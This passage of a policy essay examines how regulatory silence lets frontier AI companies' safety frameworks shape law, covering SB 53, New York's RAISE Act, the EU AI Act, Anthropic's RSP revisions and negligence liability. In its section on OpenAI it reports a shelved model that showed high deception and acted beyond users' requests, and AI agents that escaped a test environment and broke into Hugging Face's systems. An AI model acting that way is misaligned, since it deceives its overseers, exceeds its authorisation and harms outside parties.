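# How regulatory silence sets the default rules for frontier AI

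## What regulatory silence is and how it can produce rules

Regulatory silence occurs when a government has the power to decide a question but has not decided it, whether by choice, deadlock or delay. In frontier AI, the development of the most capable general-purpose models, the undecided questions include what tests a model must pass before release, who runs them, and what happens if it fails. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have to settle these questions themselves for each model they release.

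Some of their answers stay inside one company and change with its management. Others spread until courts, customers and legislators treat them as standard practice, and a legislature that takes up the question late starts from that practice.

Regulatory silence occurs when a particular government leaves a particular question undecided. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The US is hardly silent about AI in general, but a state can regulate deepfaked campaign videos in detail and still not decide when a dangerous model may go on sale.

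### The forms of silence

The simplest form of regulatory silence is the absence of a statute, and the US Congress is the main example. In September 2026, no federal AI safety bill had a critical mass of support (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). By Saxena's count, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In a November letter to two candidates for the Senate's Democratic leadership, Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the chamber was "acting too slowly". One of the two, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a campaign plan that included a promise of mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader Battle*, 2026).

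A veto produces silence after a legislature has passed a bill. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the frontier safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked three scholars to lead a study, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). Unlike inaction, a veto leaves behind a drafted text and a record of objections. In California it was also followed by a successor bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

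Legislators can also pass a law and postpone its application. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the amendment delayed the main duties for one large group of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, but duties to disclose AI interactions took effect on schedule in August 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels changed little and only gave itself more time. Colorado's law against biased automated decisions, enacted in May 2024, had been postponed to June 2026 at the earliest when Curl and Rozenshtein wrote. Postponement is a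 milder silence than having no statute, because companies can read the text and prepare for it, but they do not have to comply until the date arrives.

An agency's failure to use its powers is harder to recognise from outside, because one has to show that the agency has the power and that the power covers the question. President Trump, rejecting new legislation in September 2026, wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" If he is right, much of the federal silence comes from agencies not using powers they already have. If those powers do not cover, say, pre-release testing, the silence on testing is an ordinary case of a missing statute. Bommasani and colleagues expect regulators with broad authority to fill some gaps, though jurisdiction and internal divisions will limit what those regulators can do.

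Finally, a higher government can forbid lower ones from making rules without making any of its own. When federal law does this to the states, it is called null preemption. Unlike the other forms of silence, it also stops governments that were ready to decide.

### The default rule

When nobody has laid down a rule, something still governs what people do. Contract law has detailed rules for this situation. Suppose a bakery orders flour from a mill, and they agree on quantity and price but forget to specify where the flour will be delivered. Under American sales law, the place of delivery is then the mill. This default rule binds the bakery as firmly as a term it had signed, and a bakery that wants flour brought to its door has to bargain for it.

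The United States treats market solutions as the default for AI and regulation as a correction, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). So where the law doesn't address testing before release, the developer decides what testing to do.

In the first half of 2025, for example, no American statute defined when a model was dangerous enough to need special safeguards, so each company used its own definition. Anthropic's covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February the company saw a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter safeguards attached to this definition, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary. Google's threshold for cyberattacks was the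 ability to cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by an order of magnitude, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for that threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite these disclosures as evidence of growing risk. The disclosures are also evidence that the companies were setting the thresholds themselves, and no American statute would have prevented Anthropic from choosing a different one.

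The analogy with contracts fails on the important question of who writes the default. Legislators and judges write contract defaults in advance, often by asking what both sides would have wanted. In AI, an interested party writes the default, and the people who would suffer from a bad release have no part in the bargain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of current AI governance, similarly objects that affected people cannot contest a frontier company's deployment decisions and that the company's policy applies identically in every country, whatever people there would prefer.

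### How a practice becomes a rule

A company's choice turns into something like law in three steps. First, a government defers a decision. Then one company's practice spreads to others. Finally, departing from that practice begins to bring legal or commercial trouble.

In September 2026, Roll Call reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down. Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, after which, he said, "We could codify some of them." Wong describes how self-regulation can become law in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*. Gaps in regulation give companies a reason to write their own rules, some of those rules become industry norms, and governments may then turn this soft law (commitments and guidelines that no authority can directly enforce) into binding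 law. Wong expects the risk to be greater in AI than elsewhere because lawmakers rarely have the technical expertise and come to depend on the companies for it. She grants that self-regulation is quick and well informed, but she worries that the largest firms usually lead it and that a legislature that copies their rules also copies their priorities.

The second step does not guarantee the third. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four scenarios for governing AI models in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest because formalising what willing companies already do yields "a floor that binds only the signatories". That floor does not cover providers that never joined or anyone who modifies a model with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

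An entrenched practice is one that has become costly to change because rivals, courts, contracts, statutes or users have come to rely on it. An outside observer can look for four marks:

- Rivals copy it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.
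- Courts or contracts cite it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations* describes how voluntary standards now influence negligence findings, punitive damages and the defences open to a company. One of its examples, the AI Risk Management Framework, comes from a federal standards agency, so the route is open to soft law of any origin.
- Statutes adopt it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
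- Leaving it is costly. A company that wants to stop would have to retrain models, renegotiate contracts, lose users or take on liability.

The early internet is the standard historical example of the last of these, and Bommasani and colleagues recount it. The Department of Defense built the network when its users were a small, trusted community, and security was a secondary concern. A 1976 article had already documented 339 computer-related crimes. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained. By 2002 commercial providers, governments and rights holders had built on the old conventions, and the chance to secure the network's foundations had passed.

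The case is awkward for a theory about silence, though, because a government agency made the original design choices. Designs can become entrenched whether or not a government chose them, so entrenchment alone doesn't show how a practice began.

To show that silence caused a rule, one has to establish all three steps in order: a government faced the question and deferred it, the practice spread during the deferral, and it gained force only afterwards. One also has to rule out other explanations. Companies may adopt a practice because it is cheap, because customers ask for it, or because another government requires it. For example, a developer that publishes a safety framework today may be doing so to comply with California law.

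Silence can also fail to produce rules. After years of regulatory silence, disclosure was still largely voluntary in the US in June 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not settled on shared norms for transparency and remained opaque in key areas.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Carvão and colleagues trace the term to legal scholarship from 2007 and 2011, well before generative AI. In a recent example, California took nine months after the veto of SB 1047 to finish the final report that Newsom had commissioned. In that time, companies released models that reason through problems in many steps, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Not all of this slowness is a defect, since, as Wong points out, policy takes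 time partly because democratic procedure makes lawmakers hear many perspectives.

The technology scholar David Collingridge set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Later they know the effects, but change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI: measures adopted early, on limited evidence, may turn out useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities jump.

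The pacing problem prolongs the delay in lawmaking, while Collingridge described the reliance on company practices that builds up during that delay. The delay would do little lasting harm if those practices stayed easy to change, because legislators could rewrite them later.

Neither idea determines what a government should do. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, and Eguiluz and colleagues draw on his work to argue for early rules that adapt to new evidence, with the EU AI Act as their model. The EU has since postponed a large part of the Act. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the same gap between technology and law and concludes that regulators often benefit from waiting to use their authority until they know more.

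### The objection that existing law already governs AI

Rinehart also denies that there is any regulatory silence. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level, and adds discrimination cases, consumer protection authority, product recall authority and a body of court decisions. He argues that an explicit statute is just one way to govern, and often the least efficient one in a fast-moving industry. IAPP's *No new acronyms required*, written for privacy professionals, similarly argues that organisations can adapt existing legal tools to AI as they adapted them to the internet.

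A company that lies to consumers about its chatbot, or sells an employer a hiring tool that discriminates by race, can face claims under laws that do not mention AI. Bommasani and colleagues write that new technologies can be subject to oversight without new legislation, since courts apply tort, criminal and contract law to them. They also call litigation reactive and piecemeal. The Morris case supports this description, because the court ruled on Morris's conduct but left the network unchanged.

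The figure of 500 includes standards and other documents as well as regulations, so it does not measure how many binding duties a frontier developer has. No count of documents can show that a given question has an answer. General law mostly addresses questions that arise after an injury, such as who pays, how much, and whether somebody deceived or mistreated somebody else. It offers far less on what must happen before a release, including which tests a developer must run, whether an outsider must run them, and what result is bad enough to keep a model off the market.

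The bills before Congress in 2026 are a reasonable guide to what legislators think is missing. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Another House proposal would give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order a model shut down. Members of both parties would be unlikely to draft the same kinds of duty if 500 documents already contained them, though legislators do sometimes duplicate existing law.

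Curl and Rozenshtein accept that liability under general law can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for harm takes care to avoid it, but they see limits. Victims suffer the harm first and must then seek compensation through slow and uncertain proceedings. For harms that are fast or irreversible, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, a remedy may come too late.

Even a detailed AI statute can leave gaps. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* explains that the EU AI Act leaves it to technical standards to specify how providers should evaluate high-risk systems, and that for most categories those standards do not yet exist. For example, an agency might use AI to screen for benefit fraud when no standard says how often the system may wrongly flag an honest claimant. The agency or its vendor then writes its own document on the point, which serves as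 the rule for the time being. Courts applying general law also borrow from industry practice. When deciding whether a developer was negligent, they look at, among other things, what other developers do.

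## How company safety policies became law, and how they weakened while law was absent

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework. Two years later California made such frameworks mandatory for the largest developers. Five months after that, Anthropic dropped the strongest promise in its RSP.

### The if-then policy

The RSP dealt with dangers that no model yet posed, so Anthropic wrote it as conditional promises. If a model proved to have a certain capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Each set of safeguards had a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explains that it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet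 specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the first version, an escape clause in a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The second version widened the clause to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. From then on, the pause depended on what competitors did, though many readers thought it was unconditional.

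Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that policies like it would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws. It also expected that some later safeguards, such as protection against hackers working for a state, would be ones no company could provide alone, and it hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time these were needed. So the policy's higher levels made sense only if governments acted before models reached them.

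### Spread, veto and statute

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and by early 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund. In May 2024, 20 companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, international and company frameworks. It rates the Seoul text as one of the two lightest, along with a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators during the 2025 state debates. The Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit, according to the paper.

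California's legislature had tried to go much further with SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill would have placed duties on developers, the operators of the computing clusters they train on, and outside auditors. It included a "kill switch" obligation to shut down a model and its derivatives if they passed certain risk thresholds. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

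In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only above a size threshold and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties. One draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became a serious risk, but legislators removed that requirement. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 therefore applies at least as strongly to SB 53, and SB 53's lighter duties better explain why he signed it.

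The European Union was addressing the same issues. In broad terms, its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. A voluntary Code of Practice provides the details. CSIS reports that Oxford researchers compared the Code's safety chapter with the frameworks companies had already published and found a great deal of agreement.

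SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Newsom defended the state's role in his signing statement, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it be changed. In a memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments met her concerns by aligning the Act with California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

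### What the laws require

Unusually, California's legislature recorded in SB 53 that it was taking over an industry practice. The bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice". They add that the state needs a mandate because some developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient.

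Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds the two statutes nearly identical on the central duties. The table adds what companies were doing before either law existed.

| Duty | Company practice before the laws | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Leading developers publish one and can change it at will | Large developers must write, publish and follow one, review it yearly, and publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Nearly identical |
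| Report on a new model | Voluntary | Compulsory by the time of release | Compulsory by the time of release |
| Serious incidents | No common commitment to report them | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary | Voluntary, but developers must disclose their use of it | Voluntary, but developers must disclose their use of it |
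| Whistleblowers | In Anthropic's proposal to legislators, absent from the Seoul commitments | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel | None |
| Withholding a dangerous model | Pledged at Seoul | No duty | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.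 A model that helped a terrorist kill 20 people would fall outside this definition, whereas the European Code requires a developer to report a single death within ten days.

The EU also sets its size threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can designate smaller models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and around 15 more that only the European rules would cover. The count of three is probably too low, because it includes no Anthropic models, yet Anthropic publishes a compliance document that covers SB 53.

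The statutes did add requirements that went beyond companies' routine practice. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. In California, they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. New York goes further on administration by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will collect statements from large developers naming their owners and can issue regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will also pay the cost of running the scheme, as Gluck notes.

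But neither law specifies which tests a developer must run, and Gluck points out that this leaves open how much testing is enough to comply. The laws also don't specify what test result should keep a model off the market. The developer still decides when a model is too dangerous to sell, though its decision must now follow a document that the state requires it to publish.

### Which provisions survived

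CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed and that "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes the kill switch from SB 1047. Legislators removed a ban on deploying high-risk models from an early version of RAISE. They also removed the bill's protection for whistleblowers and, after fierce opposition, its requirement for third-party evaluation. In California, legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because RAISE and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it once it had passed in its less controversial form.

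Lawmakers may have adopted the companies' practice simply because it was sound, and a fair amount of evidence supports this. A California Legislature analysis lists three sponsors of SB 53, all advocacy organisations rather than developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned, recommended transparency. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible. It is also hard to object to requiring developers to plan for dangerous capabilities in advance and publish the plan.

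A measure that experts recommended and companies resisted is a better test of whether lawmakers chose on merit, because it should have survived if they did. Third-party evaluation is one such measure. The California report proposed it, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the European Code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Both California and New York dropped it. Whistleblower protection is a less clear test. The same report recommended it, and CSIS calls such protections highly effective and cheap, but Anthropic's proposal also included them, so at least one large developer had no objection. California kept them and New York dropped them. The kill switch is poor evidence either way, because many people who wanted strict regulation also thought SB 1047 went too far.

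Illinois is the main exception to the CSIS finding. Its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires third-party evaluation. Legislators can therefore sometimes go beyond what companies already do, even with a requirement that the industry fought elsewhere.

Companies scored poorly in assessments of how they carried out their frameworks. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-rated company 34 percent. These grades are compatible with the legislature's view that frameworks were a good idea unevenly applied. A mandate is a reasonable response to that problem, but a weaker one if the frameworks themselves have a design flaw. Anthropic reported such a flaw in February 2026, when it said the capability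 thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. SB 53, by then in force, requires every large developer to describe how it defines and assesses these thresholds.

The order of events also makes it harder to claim that silence produced these laws. Most of the early spread of safety frameworks, including the Seoul commitments, came before Newsom's veto. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt and publish a safety protocol, so frameworks would also have become compulsory in California if he had signed it. The computing threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on all these texts at about the same time. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair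 of another of the European Code's working groups.

Delay therefore had a narrower effect than letting companies write the law. The vetoed bill had included the framework as one duty among many, and when legislators returned to the subject, the framework was the part that companies already accepted. The soundness of frameworks is enough to explain why the laws include them, but industry opposition is the more convincing explanation for what the laws omit, especially third-party evaluation.

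### What the third version of Anthropic's policy removed

While legislators were writing frameworks into law, developers were making their own more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI added a sentence to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP, that allows it to change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected at once. The sentence resembles the escape clause Anthropic already had in its footnote.

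Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 with version 3 of the RSP. The new version removed the language that had implied a pause whenever risks were above acceptable levels, and it stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of current models. It also changed Anthropic's commitment to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

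Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of its entry-level remote researchers. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. That would take a much more powerful model, and Anthropic no longer has to make the affirmative case.

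Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It still commits to at least the ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do. It also added two kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls "nonbinding" but will grade itself on in public. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable.

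The company gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial did not prove that the risk was high. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished. Second, federal policy had turned towards competitiveness, and efforts on safety had made no real progress at that level. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had judged that its own top security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have formally kept its promises by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but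 it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Two of these three reasons concern government inaction. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that governments would be ready to act by the time models reached the higher levels, and in 2026 it cited their slowness as a reason to redesign the policy. A company has an interest in blaming governments and rivals for a decision that also makes its business easier. Still, the explanation fits the original policy, whose later levels relied on outside help that never came.

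Critics said that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. Williams and Freund think that removing it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. A broken promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will attract far less attention. They also fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on the RSP will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own without adding any new reporting. And they argue that if the problem is that any company that slows down alone will fall behind, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has.

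Defenders of the change argue that the old promise to pause was never credible. Williams and Freund describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the pause and obeyed it, and fallen behind less careful rivals. It could have kept the pause and invoked the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the pause and explain why. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, also argues that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to view it more favourably, mainly because they value the new reports.

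Candour justifies admitting that the pause was conditional, but Anthropic could have admitted that and kept its old starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In an industry where no company moves first, the new policy leaves very little of the pressure towards caution that the old one provided.

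### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

Sociologists use the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual process in which people in an organisation repeatedly break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the breach becomes normal. The concept comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable, and by the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

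Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this account to AI companies. From the *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, they draw four mechanisms:

- Production pressure turns safety work into an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to slow down.
- Past success gives false assurance, because people read the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
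- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from those with the authority to act on them. Nobody has to conceal anything, since the division of labour is enough.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators grow close to the firms they regulate.

The fourth mechanism, self-certification, bears most directly on safety frameworks. In the Boeing case, the company's own employees did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in responsible scaling policies, which AI companies write, apply and enforce on themselves. They add that when an industry has no mature standard, people judge the next decision against current practice. Regulatory silence leaves an industry without such a standard almost by definition.

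Some events between 2023 and 2026 fit the account. Anthropic reversed its starting point, much as the burden of proof was reversed before the *Challenger* launch, and competition drove both changes. OpenAI's clause about rivals allows it to lower its own requirements after a lapse at another company.

Version 3 as a whole fits normalised deviance less well. People inside that process do not notice it, and Vaughan contrasted it with deliberate calculation, in which managers weigh the drawbacks of a safety rule and choose to drop it. Anthropic's change looks much more like calculation, because the company announced it, listed what it was giving up and published its reasons. The distinction matters for policy because training staff to recognise gradual drift would not have prevented a deliberate decision, but a rule that also bound Anthropic's competitors might have.

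The method also has a weakness, because Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases for how thoroughly investigators had documented them, and all three ended in disaster. As they say, the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often an organisation under the same pressures corrects itself.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In one example of correction, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond users' requests without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports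 that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions.

Production pressure was probably intense, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, yet OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE sets a level of deception above which a developer must withhold a model, so OpenAI applied its own standard. This case counts against the view that company standards always give way to commercial interests.

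Events in the preceding months partly explain this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in for a week. It then paused training new models for two weeks, isolated its test environments and added monitoring, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" a critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later shelved, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the news. OpenAI also declared its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as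 Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block a model even from internal use.

The company had tightened its rules only weeks before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so they had had little time to erode. It tightened them after an intrusion into another company's systems, which is far harder to accept as normal than the wear on a seal in the *Challenger* case. Industry opinion had also shifted. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The episode is good evidence that a company standard can hold soon after an alarming incident, but *Challenger* gives reason to doubt that it would hold after two quiet years.

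The published comparisons measure GPT-6.1 Astra against its predecessor. If a new model only has to be no worse than the last one, the standard depends on what the company has already released. Barkett and colleagues warn that each generation deployed without catastrophe lowers expectations for the next.

Companies also do not tighten their safety measures at the same time. In August, days before OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work, Anthropic insisted that its own measures were strong enough for it to continue (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Yet in April, two months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic had acted more cautiously than its written commitments required. It withheld a model called Mythos from public release because the model could find security flaws, and gave it only to vetted organisations. CSIS observes that no authority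 could have compelled this decision, and that another company might have decided otherwise for commercial reasons.

### Whether the new laws fix the norm

A law that requires companies to follow their own published policies could, in principle, prevent a retreat like version 3. SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding while that framework is in effect. If the framework promises a certain safeguard for any model that crosses its biological threshold, and the developer releases such a model without the safeguard, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the duty covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

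It would be easier for the same developer to delete the safeguard from its framework first and publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 sets no minimum for safeguards. Even if the statute had governed the RSP, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause commitment, because it published the new version with its reasons, and the law requires little more. The law therefore requires a framework but lets the developer strengthen or weaken it.

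Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal obligations from their wider policies. Anthropic addresses the statutory requirements in public documents separate from the RSP, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a Frontier Governance Framework for the legal requirements of California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and covers practices that go beyond the law.

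A company may have good reasons to keep an experimental policy apart from a legal filing. SB 53 also encourages the separation. Every promise in the statutory document exposes the company to penalties, so a cautious lawyer will keep that document modest and put the ambitious promises elsewhere. If the law works this way in practice, its rules on amendment protect the less demanding document. But the attorney general might not accept the division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. In any case, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to a voluntary policy.

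Having to justify a change in public may deter a company from making one it can't defend, and a legislature that reads several such justifications in a row will know that standards are slipping. New York's new office can require additional reports, which would make slippage easier to see, but the powers Wiley describes do not include setting a minimum level of safety. The EU is better protected on paper, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risk regardless of what their frameworks say. Illinois at least requires an evaluation by someone outside the company.

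SB 53 ties the law even more closely to the industry by requiring each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support", and if those standards are strict, this requirement will help spread them. But if developers follow Anthropic in treating a pause as something only the whole industry can promise, the consensus the law refers to will no longer include a pause.

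## How courts use industry practice when no statute sets the standard

American judges and juries do not have to accept the industry's consensus and can find that a whole industry has been careless. They do so under negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by taking too little care. This law applies to AI developers even without an AI statute.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

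Suppose a developer releases a model after two days of security testing, and a criminal uses it to write a program that wrecks the machinery in a factory. The factory's owner sues the developer. As Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a plaintiff has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not:

- The developer owed the owner a duty of care. Courts usually treat this as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants rarely dispute it. They have a better argument when a third party did the harm, because courts often find no duty to prevent other people's wrongs unless the defendant made the danger worse.
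- The developer breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care.
- The breach caused the harm. Proper testing would have prevented the attack, and the developer could have foreseen harm of that general kind.
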